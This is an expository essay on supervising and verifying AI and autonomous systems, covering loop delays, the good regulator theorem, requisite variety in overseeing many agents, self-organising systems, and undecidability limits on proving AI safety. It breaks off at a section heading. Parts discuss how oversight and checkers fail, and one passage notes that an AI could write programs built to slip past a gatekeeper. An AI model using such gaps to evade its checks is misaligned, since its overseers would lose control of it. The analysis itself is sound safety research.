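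A short pencil is much harder to balance than a metre stick, mainly because it falls further before the hand can react. Control engineers measure this difficulty with the complementary sensitivity of a feedback loop, which is the factor by which the loop passes sensor errors on to the system at each frequency. If a deviation grows at rate p and the total delay in the loop is T, no linear controller can bring the peak of the complementary sensitivity below e^(pT), the factor by which the deviation grows during the delay. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the minimum peak is about 2 for the metre stick and 7 for a 15-centimetre pencil.

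On a mission to the asteroid belt, signals may take 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back. Consider two faults on a spacecraft that controllers on Earth try to correct:

- **Slow:** a drift that doubles every ten hours. The growth rate p is 0.00116 per minute, pT is 0.046, and the peak is at least 1.05.
- **Fast:** a wobble that doubles every four minutes. The growth rate p is 0.173 per minute, pT is 6.9, and the peak is at least 1,024.

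In the slow case the delay hardly matters. In the fast case, a sensor error of one millimetre at the worst frequency moves the spacecraft by at least a metre. The same peak limits how wrong the controllers' model of the spacecraft can be, and in this case an error of about 0.1 percent could make the loop unstable. Engineers want the peak to stay fairly close to 1, but it reaches 2 when the delay equals one doubling time. The delay includes the supervisor's thinking time as well as the signal's travel time.

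The bound applies only to processes whose deviations grow if nobody acts. A late instruction delays a parked delivery robot but does not make a deviation grow. Engineers can also add a fast controller to an unstable process and leave people to supervise the stable combination. Some fighter aircraft, for example, are unstable by design, and a computer continually steadies them while the pilot steers. Similarly, a supervisor on Earth can steer a spacecraft that steadies itself.

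A supervisor can sometimes save time by acting on the cause of a disturbance before any error appears. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body produce more heat only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin detect a cold wind earlier, so the body can respond before the blood temperature falls. Regulation that waits for an error always leaves some variation, while regulation by causes could in principle be perfect. Similarly, a taxi company that hears of a power cut at once could instruct its cars before the requests arrive. However, acting on causes will not stabilise a process that runs away by itself.

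### Does a supervisor need a model of the system?

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," sounds surprising because the cow in their paper regulates its temperature without a theory of weather. If the title were true in the everyday sense of "model," nobody could supervise an AI agent without understanding how it works. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but there is debate over whether it shows what its title claims.

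The theorem concerns a system with states S and a regulator with responses R, which together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response that led to one outcome and sometimes a response that led to another. It could shift its choices towards whichever outcome was more common overall. That would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. In any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome.
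2. The regulator can then drop all but one of those responses without changing any outcome. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system.

In the theorem, "model" means only this rule. In the drone example, the rule is a list matching nine drifts with three commands, and it contains nothing about air pressure. Conant and Ashby state that some optimal regulators are not models, though they describe these as unnecessarily complex.

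In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that a regulator that just copied the system's state to its output would count as a model. He also points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of that state. A first repair gives the regulator only data from which it could work out the state. Its responses must still depend only on the state, but it might never work the state out internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes another restriction by allowing chance to affect the outcome.

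Wentworth's main repair gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, information must arrive in stages, and storage must be limited enough that the regulator keeps as little as possible. The later information must also determine which of many different problems the regulator faces, so that any difference in its beliefs could matter to some decision. Under these conditions, the least the regulator can store is the probability of each possible state of the system, given the earlier evidence. A nurse writing a handover note at the end of a shift is in a similar position. The note has to be short, but nobody knows which patient will get worse overnight or how, so it must sum up the condition of all of them.

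Researchers have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model, so Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer first decides which states are acceptable, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A machine is a good regulator if there is at least one set of acceptable states that it and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then always interpret the machine as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. The beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer, since another observer might attribute different ones. The result covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

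None of these theorems shows that a supervisor must understand a system's inner workings. A supervisor whose only response is an emergency stop needs only to distinguish situations that call for stopping from those that don't. That may still be very hard, as it was for reviewers of AI agents whose errors surfaced long after the agents made them. The theorems show that a suitable rule exists, but not how much effort it takes to find or apply. Wentworth's conditions fit a general overseer better, because such an overseer may have to answer many kinds of question about a system and so needs to know much more about it.

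### Does human oversight fail "mathematically, not managerially"?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue from the law of requisite variety that it does when people have no help. According to them, the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed. They write A for the behaviour that needs regulating and O for the oversight system, and give this condition for adequate oversight:

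H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Every supervisor meets this condition as written, so it cannot show that human oversight fails. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which is never greater than the entropy of either one. A supervisor who sleeps through the shift has H(O) = 0 and learns nothing about the agents, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.

Ashby's inequality supports a stronger version. If the condition on the columns holds and people can tolerate at most K bits of variety in the outcome, then the supervisors' responses need at least H(A) − K bits of variety. Oversight that falls short of this must fail, however hard people try. Whether it falls short depends on facts about the agents and the staff.

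Combinatorial growth matters less than it may seem, because variety measured in bits adds up across independent agents. If 200 agents each choose among eight actions, there are 8^200 possible combinations, a number with 181 digits, but that is only 600 bits, or three per agent. Interaction cannot raise the agents' joint entropy above the sum of their separate entropies, although each agent's options may multiply as it gains tools and contacts. If every agent acts once every ten minutes, the 200 together produce at most one bit per second, a tenth of the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for one person.

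A single person still couldn't check 200 agents properly. A careful review might take a minute, and in that time 20 agents would start a new action. Ashby's law leaves out this difficulty because its regulator sees each disturbance before responding and knows the whole table of outcomes. A reviewer has to find out what the agent did and whether it matters, which usually takes much longer than choosing a response.

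Real agents also write long texts and programs, each containing far more than three bits. Most of that variety makes no difference to any outcome people care about. An agent might phrase an email to a customer in a million ways, but if the only concern is whether it reveals someone else's data, the supervisor has to distinguish just two kinds of email. Telukunta and colleagues restrict A to behaviour that requires regulation, but their argument for combinatorial growth concerns behaviour in general, and they don't show that the variety of dangerous behaviour grows as fast.

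The variety of human oversight is fixed only for a given person in a given job. Ashby noted in 1958 that the limit for a team of n people might be n times the individual limit if the team is efficiently organised. An employer decides how many people to hire, what they see and how many agents to run. The claim is right about a small staff with no tools that faces ever more kinds of harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that human oversight in general has reached that point.

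### How can people supervise more than they can follow?

Telukunta and colleagues also offer two remedies from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to organisations. One is to amplify the supervisor's variety, and the other is to attenuate, or reduce, the system's variety. Telukunta and colleagues write the requirement as V(human) × G ≥ V(agents), where G is the gain from measures such as sorting alerts automatically and passing only exceptions to people. They insist that it must hold at peak load, not just on average. This fits the San Francisco power cut, when the requests came in a spike.

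Unlike the first condition, the variety requirement can fail, but it is hard to apply because variety depends on how finely an observer classifies behaviour. An assessor who counts every wording of an email as a separate behaviour will find a huge shortfall, while one who counts only "safe" and "unsafe" may find none. The requirement becomes useful once people have listed the outcomes they want to prevent and the responses available for each.

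Attenuation works best when it changes what the system can do. If a purchasing agent can pay only approved suppliers, and only up to a fixed sum, many errors become impossible and nobody has to watch for them. Telukunta and colleagues include this kind of restriction among their controls. However, an agent with fewer options will fail at some legitimate tasks.

Summarizing what supervisors see saves them reading time but does not limit what the agents can do. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, information that never reaches the supervisor cannot improve the supervisor's choices. Beer gave the example of a hospital report that states the patients' average temperature and so hides the one patient with a fever. He therefore recommended a separate channel for severe warnings that skips the usual layers of management, and Telukunta and colleagues propose the same for AI agents.

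Amplification lets one human decision determine many actions. Starlink's staff set a collision threshold for the whole network, and a swarm commander chooses a tactic instead of steering each vehicle. The law still holds because the machines supply the missing variety, much as a crane's engine supplies the energy its operator lacks. In both cases, the people and machines together form the regulator, and the people have given up choosing individual responses.

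They must also supervise the amplifier, because it can fail. Software that sorts alerts may discard an important one, and a badly chosen threshold affects every satellite that uses it. Amplification reduces people's work only if the amplifier fails in fewer ways than the original system, or slowly enough for them to notice and correct it. The same applies when the amplifier is an AI system that helps people oversee another AI system.

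## Must such systems be emergent and partly self-directed?

In the early 2000s, two groups of engineers concluded that the largest technical systems would have to manage themselves. One group worked on business computing and called its programme autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. The other, mostly in Germany, focused on cars and factories and called its programme organic computing. Their papers and Cotsaftis's work on complex systems supply the premises of the necessity argument, but none contains the whole argument.

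### The argument in five steps

1. People can no longer run the largest systems by hand. IBM's *Autonomic Computing*, a manifesto from October 2001, warned that computer networks needed decisions faster than any person could make them. It also cited estimates that supporting a billion internet users would take more than 200 million IT workers.
2. Designers cannot write down the right behaviour for every situation in advance. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, observe that the more connected systems become, the less their designers can anticipate how the components will interact. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*, conclude that designers must leave the components some freedom to organise themselves.
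3. The system must therefore make some design decisions itself while it runs. Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, in *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, describe this transfer from design time to run time as a general principle of organic computing.
4. In a large network, the parts must make these decisions among themselves, so the behaviour of the whole will be emergent. Kephart and Chess expect self-management to come at least as much from interactions among the parts as from inside each one, as in an ant colony.
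5. Operators must then hand over some choice of goals and methods as well. According to Cotsaftis, once the parts act on one another strongly enough, the operator can no longer control their exact paths. The operator gives the system a task instead, and the system needs some "intelligence" to carry it out.

Kephart and Chess call autonomic computing "the only option remaining", but they still have people set the policies and don't suggest that machines should choose their own final goals. In their main example, a company installs five new modules in its accounting software. Within minutes, automatic tests find errors in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. It then works out which module caused the trouble and sends a report to a human programmer, who fixes it. The system chooses how to recover while pursuing a goal that people gave it, which is to produce correct accounts.

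### Automation without adaptation

Automation means that a machine takes over a task from people, even if it follows the same rule every time. An adaptive system also changes its own rules or settings while it runs. The IBM manifesto gives an example of automation without adaptation. In the 1920s, the American telephone company AT&T introduced automatic switching, which let it meet the growing demand for telephones without running out of people to work the switchboards. The switches connected whatever number the caller dialled.

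Decisions in the air are more urgent. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each one by the closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, it tells the pilots to climb or descend when the result falls to about 35 seconds and the aircraft are too close in height. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are then almost nine nautical miles apart. The two computers coordinate by radio so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If both pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address switches.

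A controller could hardly do this by voice, since the radar picture may be several seconds old and the pilots need about five seconds to react. Yet the rules of TCAS are fixed, and its designers did not list every possible encounter. The rules use little more than distance, height and how fast each is changing, so they also work for aircraft that did not exist when the designers wrote them. Designers may be able to write a rule that covers every situation without foreseeing each one, if a few measurable quantities determine the right action.

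If no simple rule is available, a computer can work out the rules before the system goes into service. For ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, engineers modelled how aircraft and pilots tend to move and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds and stored it in a table, which the aircraft uses in flight. Engineers can also train a driverless car's vision system on millions of images and then freeze it, and it will still recognise pedestrians it has never seen. Nobody wrote these rules by hand, but they do not change in operation.

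### Adaptation without self-organisation

Kantert and colleagues mention controllers that gradually adjust their control rule as an aircraft burns fuel. This is adaptation but not self-organisation, because a single controller does it.

Central adaptation also works on a much larger scale, even in the data centres that autonomic computing was meant for. In 2015, Google's engineers described Borg, which uses a central program to assign work to computers in groups of typically about 10,000. If a machine fails, Borg restarts its work elsewhere. Every few seconds, it also estimates how much capacity each task really needs and lends the spare capacity to less urgent work. Borg therefore repairs and tunes itself much as Kephart and Chess had hoped, but under central control. The internet passed a billion users around 2005 without anything like 200 million IT workers, probably partly because of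 this kind of automation.

Central control can also avoid a single point of failure. Borg keeps five copies of its central program, and another copy takes over if the leading one fails. Tasks already running continue even if the central program stops altogether.

### Self-organisation without self-chosen goals

A power grid has to keep supply equal to demand from second to second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Each station that takes part in frequency control measures this fall for itself and raises its output in proportion. With a typical setting, known as a 5 percent droop, the rule is:

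Extra output / capacity = (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / 0.05

Suppose a 600-megawatt (MW) generator fails, and the remaining stations have a total capacity of 30,000 MW, with enough in reserve to replace the lost output. They must increase their output by 2 percent of their capacity, so the frequency settles 0.1 percent below 50 hertz, at 49.95 hertz. A 1,000 MW station adds 20 MW, and a 200 MW station adds 4 MW. Each station can calculate its share from the frequency alone, so nobody has to assign the shares and the stations exchange no messages.

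The sharing is self-organised, but every station follows a fixed rule towards a target that people chose. The sharing is barely emergent in Bedau's sense, since an engineer can work out the result on paper. Over the next few minutes, a central controller sends the stations new targets and brings the frequency back to 50 hertz.

Self-organisation can even increase an operator's control. Cotsaftis gives the example of a dog herding cattle. A hundred cattle wandering freely over a meadow have 200 degrees of freedom, because each can move in two dimensions, while the dog has only two. The dog crowds them together until they influence one another so strongly that they move as one. The herd then has only two degrees of freedom, and the dog can steer it. Cotsaftis thought in 2007 that engineers could not yet do the same with machines. The ring-road experiments, in which one automated car smoothed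 the flow of more than 20, suggest that engineers have begun to do this.

### What are the alternatives to delegation?

Companies and governments decide what to build, but the argument takes the size, speed and interconnection of these systems for granted. Kephart and Chess write that the march towards more interconnection "rushes ahead unabated", as if nobody could stop it. Companies and governments have at least four other options.

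Designers can slow the system down so that people have time to intervene. When something goes wrong, many spacecraft enter a safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels towards the Sun, shut down nonessential systems and wait for instructions. This works while a spacecraft is coasting through space. It doesn't work during a landing on Mars, because the landing takes about seven minutes and a signal may need more than ten to reach Earth. Slowness also costs money in commercial systems. According to Cotsaftis, the gearing of early robot arms kept the joints from disturbing one another but made the arms slow. Arms without gears were faster, but they were less precise until engineers developed better controllers.

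Designers can make the system smaller, which reduces the number of possible interactions faster than the number of parts. Cutting 100 agents to ten, for example, reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 45. However, ten agents may not be able to do the work of 100.

Designers can split a complex system into loosely coupled parts. Britain's power grid is connected to the European mainland only by direct-current cables, whose operators set how much power flows. The two grids therefore run at separate frequencies, and a fall in frequency on one side doesn't automatically spread to the other. The drawback is that extra power doesn't automatically flow to a grid that needs it. Texas also has a largely separate grid, and it could import little power when a winter storm disabled many of its power stations in February 2021.

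Finally, people can decide not to build the system, or not to use it for a particular job. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that where trust is essential, nobody should deploy a system whose developers can't show that it is trustworthy. It calls the excuse that AI is "good enough" for certain applications a dangerous lure.

All four options give up some speed, capacity or resilience. People may reasonably refuse to accept that loss, but then the necessity comes partly from what they want the system to do.

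### What do fixed rules miss?

Fixed rules work for airliners and generators partly because engineers control so much of the setting. Airliners carry standard transponders, and power stations must meet technical conditions before they connect to the grid. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, expect future autonomous systems to work under conditions that their developers can't predict, because new kinds of objects and events will appear and their combinations will multiply exponentially. Even 30 conditions that may each hold or not hold produce more than a billion combinations.

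Their example is a robot that parks cars. Customers might ask whether it will notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it, and what it will do if somebody runs after it, shouting. Distance and closing speed are enough to warn of a collision, but no short list of measurements is enough for the robot to handle these cases. Designers can train it on many examples, but it will still meet some situations unlike any of them.

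Designers have overlooked risks even in well-regulated settings. German rules once required solar installations to switch off if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them. By about 2011, there were so many that switching them all off at once could have cut supply by several times the 3,000 MW that the continental European grid keeps in reserve for sudden failures. The German government made grid operators refit more than 300,000 installations.

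A gap in the rules of TCAS contributed to a collision that killed all 71 people on two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend just before its TCAS told them to climb, and they obeyed the controller. The pilots of the other aircraft, a cargo plane, also descended, as their TCAS had told them to. TCAS could reverse its advice in some encounters, but did not do so in this one.

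Both cases support the claim that fixed rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They don't show that the systems should have rewritten their own rules, because people were able to rewrite them. Pilots now follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, and newer software reverses its advice in more situations. But European law didn't require the new software on existing airliners until December 2015, 13 years after the collision.

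Systems that adapt while running have an advantage when conditions change faster than people can revise the rules. Kantert and colleagues give the example of a smart home, where a device may have to work with another that nobody has invented yet. Shared standards solve part of this problem. An old power station can supply a new heat pump because both use the same voltage and frequency. Where no standard exists, a controller that learns may cope better than one that doesn't. Kantert and colleagues report that organic systems work well in changing environments, but they concede that good behaviour "cannot be proven" for a controller that learns.

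The other main argument for self-organisation is that decentralised systems can grow and survive the loss of parts. Sifakis considers a central agent impractical for large systems because of scale, delay and the risk of failure. Borg's central control copes with all three, but each of its groups of computers is in a single building. A central program would be of little use to a power station that had lost its connection to the control centre. It would also be of little use to NASA's planned asteroid swarm, because the planners expect to lose most of the spacecraft.

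Divided ownership can also rule out a central controller. Kephart and Chess describe networks that cross company boundaries, in which each part provides a service only if that is consistent with its own goals. Google can direct its own computers, but nobody has the authority to direct those of a thousand competing firms. These firms can still agree on fixed rules, as airlines do with TCAS, but their machines will have to negotiate within those rules.

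Sifakis warns that full decentralisation makes coordination harder and emergent behaviour more difficult to predict and control, and recommends a middle course with some hierarchy. Power grids already work this way. Stations respond to a failure locally within seconds, a central controller corrects the remaining error over minutes, and people plan production hours ahead.

### Can engineers produce emergence on purpose?

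Fromm, who argued that large computing systems need self-organisation, also doubts that engineers know how to design it. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* asks whether a predictable system with unpredictable properties is a contradiction in terms. Engineering means giving each part a fixed purpose, whereas an ant's role in its colony changes with the situation. The more autonomous an agent is, the less anyone can guarantee what it will do for the larger system, and it may even act against that system's interests.

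The founders of both programmes saw the difficulty. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006), a summary of a seminar on "controlled emergence", notes that processes that freely generate unexpected results may contradict the engineer's duty to guarantee the desired ones. In 2003, Kephart and Chess knew of no practical method for finding local rules that produce a desired global behaviour. They mention genetic algorithms as one approach, in which a computer generates many sets of rules, keeps those that perform best and varies them.

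According to Fromm, nobody can predict exactly when and where an emergent event will occur, but engineers may be able to predict what kinds of event to expect. Designing for emergence makes sense only if they can. Fromm finds no standard method for doing so beyond the scientific method. Engineers propose local rules, predict what the whole system will do, test the prediction in simulations and revise the rules. This can take a long time because useful rules may be rare. Of the 256 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, relatives of the Game of Life, Fromm counts only about 2 to 5 percent as really complex.

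Frequency control shows that engineers can design self-organisation successfully when each part has little freedom and its effect on the whole is easy to calculate. Fromm's doubts apply mainly to parts with more freedom, so they are a reason to give the parts no more freedom than the task requires, even in a system that has to organise itself.

Unwanted emergence doesn't depend on anyone's ability to design it. Sifakis expects large autonomous systems to have undesirable emergent properties even if each agent is safe on its own, such as deadlock, in which every agent waits for another to move. There is therefore much better support for the claim that such systems will have emergent side effects than for the claim that they need emergence to work.

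### How much must a system decide for itself?

Definitions of autonomy disagree, so they don't settle whether such systems must be emergent and partly self-directed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. Under this definition, people could supply all of the objectives. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a range from merely reacting to a sensor reading to self-sufficiency in a complex environment. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment, so a system that never adapts can still qualify.

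Harel and colleagues ask for more. On their account, an autonomous system performs five functions with little or no human intervention:

- **Perception:** it interprets what its sensors detect.
- **Reflection:** it builds a model of its surroundings and keeps it up to date.
- **Goal management:** it chooses which of its goals matter in the current situation.
- **Planning:** it works out how to achieve them.
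- **Self-adaptation:** it adjusts its goals and methods over time through learning and reasoning.

Sifakis also distinguishes reactive behaviour, which responds to the outside world, from proactive behaviour, in which a system detects a problem with its own condition and sets itself a goal to fix it. For example, a car whose battery falls below 15 percent might choose between two charging stations and a return to base. Sifakis argues that reactive behaviour is enough for simple tasks but not for full autonomy.

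It would be circular to conclude from such a definition that a given job needs a system that sets its own goals, since the job may not need full autonomy. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their charging docks by a fixed rule. A fixed rule is harder to write for another of Sifakis's examples, a factory delivery robot with a faulty sensor. The robot takes several packages to the wrong places, so the other machines stop treating its deliveries as reliable. It could ask for a diagnostic check, make test deliveries or have a person verify its work, and the best choice depends on how urgent the waiting deliveries are. Even here, the robot chooses only an intermediate goal, because its designers decided that it should deliver packages and keep the trust of the other machines.

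The claim holds only under certain conditions. If people want a system to keep working when they can't respond in time, they have to automate its responses, but fixed rules may be enough. The system needs to choose some of its own methods and intermediate goals only if the situations it meets are too varied for rules prepared in advance, and if stopping to wait for help would do too much harm. It needs self-organisation only if distance, unreliable connections or divided ownership rule out a central controller. Neither the asteroid swarm nor the parking robot needs to choose its own final goals, but by these tests there is a good case for giving the swarm both abilities, while the robot can usually stop and call somebody.

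## Can good behaviour be proved in advance?

Anyone who sends a swarm where help can't arrive in time would like proof, before launch, that it will stay within its limits. A proof is a chain of logical steps from a description of the system to a statement about everything it might do, so unlike a test, it covers cases that nobody has tried. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no general method can produce such proofs for all programs. This doesn't mean that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI system safe, though some writers conclude that it does. Proof has other limits that matter more in practice.

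### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

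The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic, non-trivial property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. An example is never giving the command to open the valve. A computer can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that property concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting.

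The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a checker can always tell whether a program will ever open the valve.
2. Take any program M and any input w. The aim is to find out whether M stops on w.
3. Write a new program N, which first runs M on w without passing on any of M's outputs, and then opens the valve.
4. Ask the checker about N. If M stops, N goes on to open the valve. If M runs for ever, N never reaches its second step, so the valve stays shut.
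5. The checker's answer about N therefore reveals whether M stops. Since this works for any M and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to verify particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never open a valve. Larger programs take more work, but in 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires.

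Some short programs are very hard to verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open in November 2026. Some safe programs cannot even be proved safe from a given set of mathematical axioms. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, one example is a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and opens the safe if it finds one. An engineer is unlikely to write such a program by accident, and a designer who wants a proof can avoid writing one.

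### Does this make superintelligence uncontainable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They define containment as deciding whether a program will harm humans when it runs on a given input, and letting it run only if it won't. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if the computation stops. A perfect harm checker would have to decide whether the computation stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

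The argument assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any computer program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. But an ordinary laptop can also simulate any program, within the limits of its memory, and people contain laptops well enough by not connecting them to anything dangerous. The argument also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which the controller must stop every harmful run and allow all the others. A controller that stopped every run would keep everyone safe but would not meet this definition. The theorem shows that no controller can correctly separate harmful runs from harmless ones in every case, but safety does not require that.

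Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, but expect even the best to have a small error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. However, a checker can be designed to err only by rejecting safe programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also points out that the argument leaves room for practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

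*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. This is true in one sense. If a system will run any program its users supply, no method can predict, for every possible request, whether the system will finish. Engineers may still be able to prove that it can't send email if nobody has connected it to a mail server.

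Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no method can check every possible AI system. They argue that developers can instead start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. Their example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and so always stops. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each output. For an input of 1,000 bits, about as long as a text message, that is roughly 10^301 inputs.

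The title of their paper overstates the role of halting. A program could take a number n, run M for n steps, and open the valve if M has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but whether any input makes it open the valve would still depend on whether M ever stops. Checking is possible only because the network's inputs also have a fixed length. An AI agent calls its network repeatedly and keeps notes between calls, so its designers would also have to limit the number of calls and the size of the notes.

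Melo and colleagues regard exhaustive checking as impractical and prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that halts, but Melo and colleagues call writing the judge the main difficulty. A judge that detects bad medical advice is much harder to write than one that rejects probabilities greater than 1.

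### What do the 2026 results add?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem remains even for finite machines. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Given enough time, a checker could exhaustively examine one finite computer, but no checker can settle every such question for finite computers of all sizes at once. This limit matters only to someone who needs a guarantee for all sizes, which a spacecraft does not require because its amount of memory is known.

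The more ambitious part of the paper is about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita argues that even if people know such a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will still be safe after its next change, so only a system that has stopped changing what it does can remain certified as safe. The theorem behind this claim covers the broader question of whether a system's status stays the same when nobody knows whether it was safe to begin with.

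The claim fails for the paper's own example, in which "safe" means that the system answers every input, and each change leaves it able to answer at most one. Any change therefore makes a safe system unsafe, so a checker that always outputs "it won't stay safe" is right about every system that was safe before. The claim does hold for some other kinds of change, such as one after which the system works properly only if some computation in the old version would have stopped, but it doesn't hold for self-modification in general.

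Developers can also restrict which changes a system may make to itself. For example, they might let it install a new version only with a computer-checked proof that the version stays within the same limits. The system could then keep changing without losing its certificate, but it would have to forgo some safe changes because it couldn't find proofs for them. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of arrangement but treats it as a sacrifice of generality or speed.

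Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A short, simple program can check proofs that a far more capable system produces. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that whether a particular system ever fails is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour".

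Pérez-Acle's result is more careful. It concerns a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must decide whether each may run, using only evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

- **Safety:** the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.
- **Confidentiality:** what the program publishes does not depend on a secret.
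- **Response:** the program eventually answers every request.

A gatekeeper can confirm any breach of the safety rule by running the program until it opens the safe, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that obeys the rule. For the other two rules, no method can confirm every breach either. If one run of a program publishes a report and a second run, with a different secret, has so far published nothing, the second run may never publish, which would leak information about the secret, or it may just be slow.

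A finite record can show whether a program published a signed approval before acting, but it can't settle a claim about "never" or "always eventually". Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need checkable rules to require a visible act. This advice helps only if the act is worth requiring, since a program can also sign an approval for a bad plan.

These results assume that programs may run for ever with unlimited memory. If each program has a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program for T steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The hard case is again a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before step T, the program has time left to make that answer wrong.

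Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of eight steps missed 30.2 percent, but a test of 128 steps missed none. But random instructions are a poor model of software written by an AI, and an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could write exactly the hard cases. The gatekeeper's best defence is to refuse whatever it can't prove safe.

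### What does a cautious checker cost?

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program. A simple sound checker rejects every program whose text contains the forbidden command. It is fast, but it also rejects safe programs in which the command is on a line that never runs.

More sophisticated checkers reject fewer safe programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that every sound checker fails to approve infinitely many of them. One such program is only slightly longer than the checker. It searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker approved this program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would be unsound because it had approved an unsafe program. With a sound checker, the search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but never approved. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers,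 and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

The share of ordinary programs that sound methods can certify varies widely. In Pérez-Acle's tests on every valid program of up to four instructions, over a small set of registers and constants, sound methods certified 98.2 percent for safety. On tiny models of machines, the simple rule "no forbidden operation anywhere" accepted 71.9 percent of the safe three-state models but only 47.3 percent of the safe five-state models.

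For years, the Linux operating system has let programmers add small programs, called eBPF programs, to its core only if a verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs too, but the programmer usually rewrites the code in a form it accepts, so these rejections mostly cause delay and inconvenience. The verifier is also a program, and attackers have exploited mistakes in it, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a program is safe.

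Rejecting a safe program does less harm before a launch than during a mission. A programmer on Earth can spend another week on the rejected program, but there is no time to find a better proof when a spacecraft is about to hit an asteroid.

### Could NASA prove that a swarm would behave?

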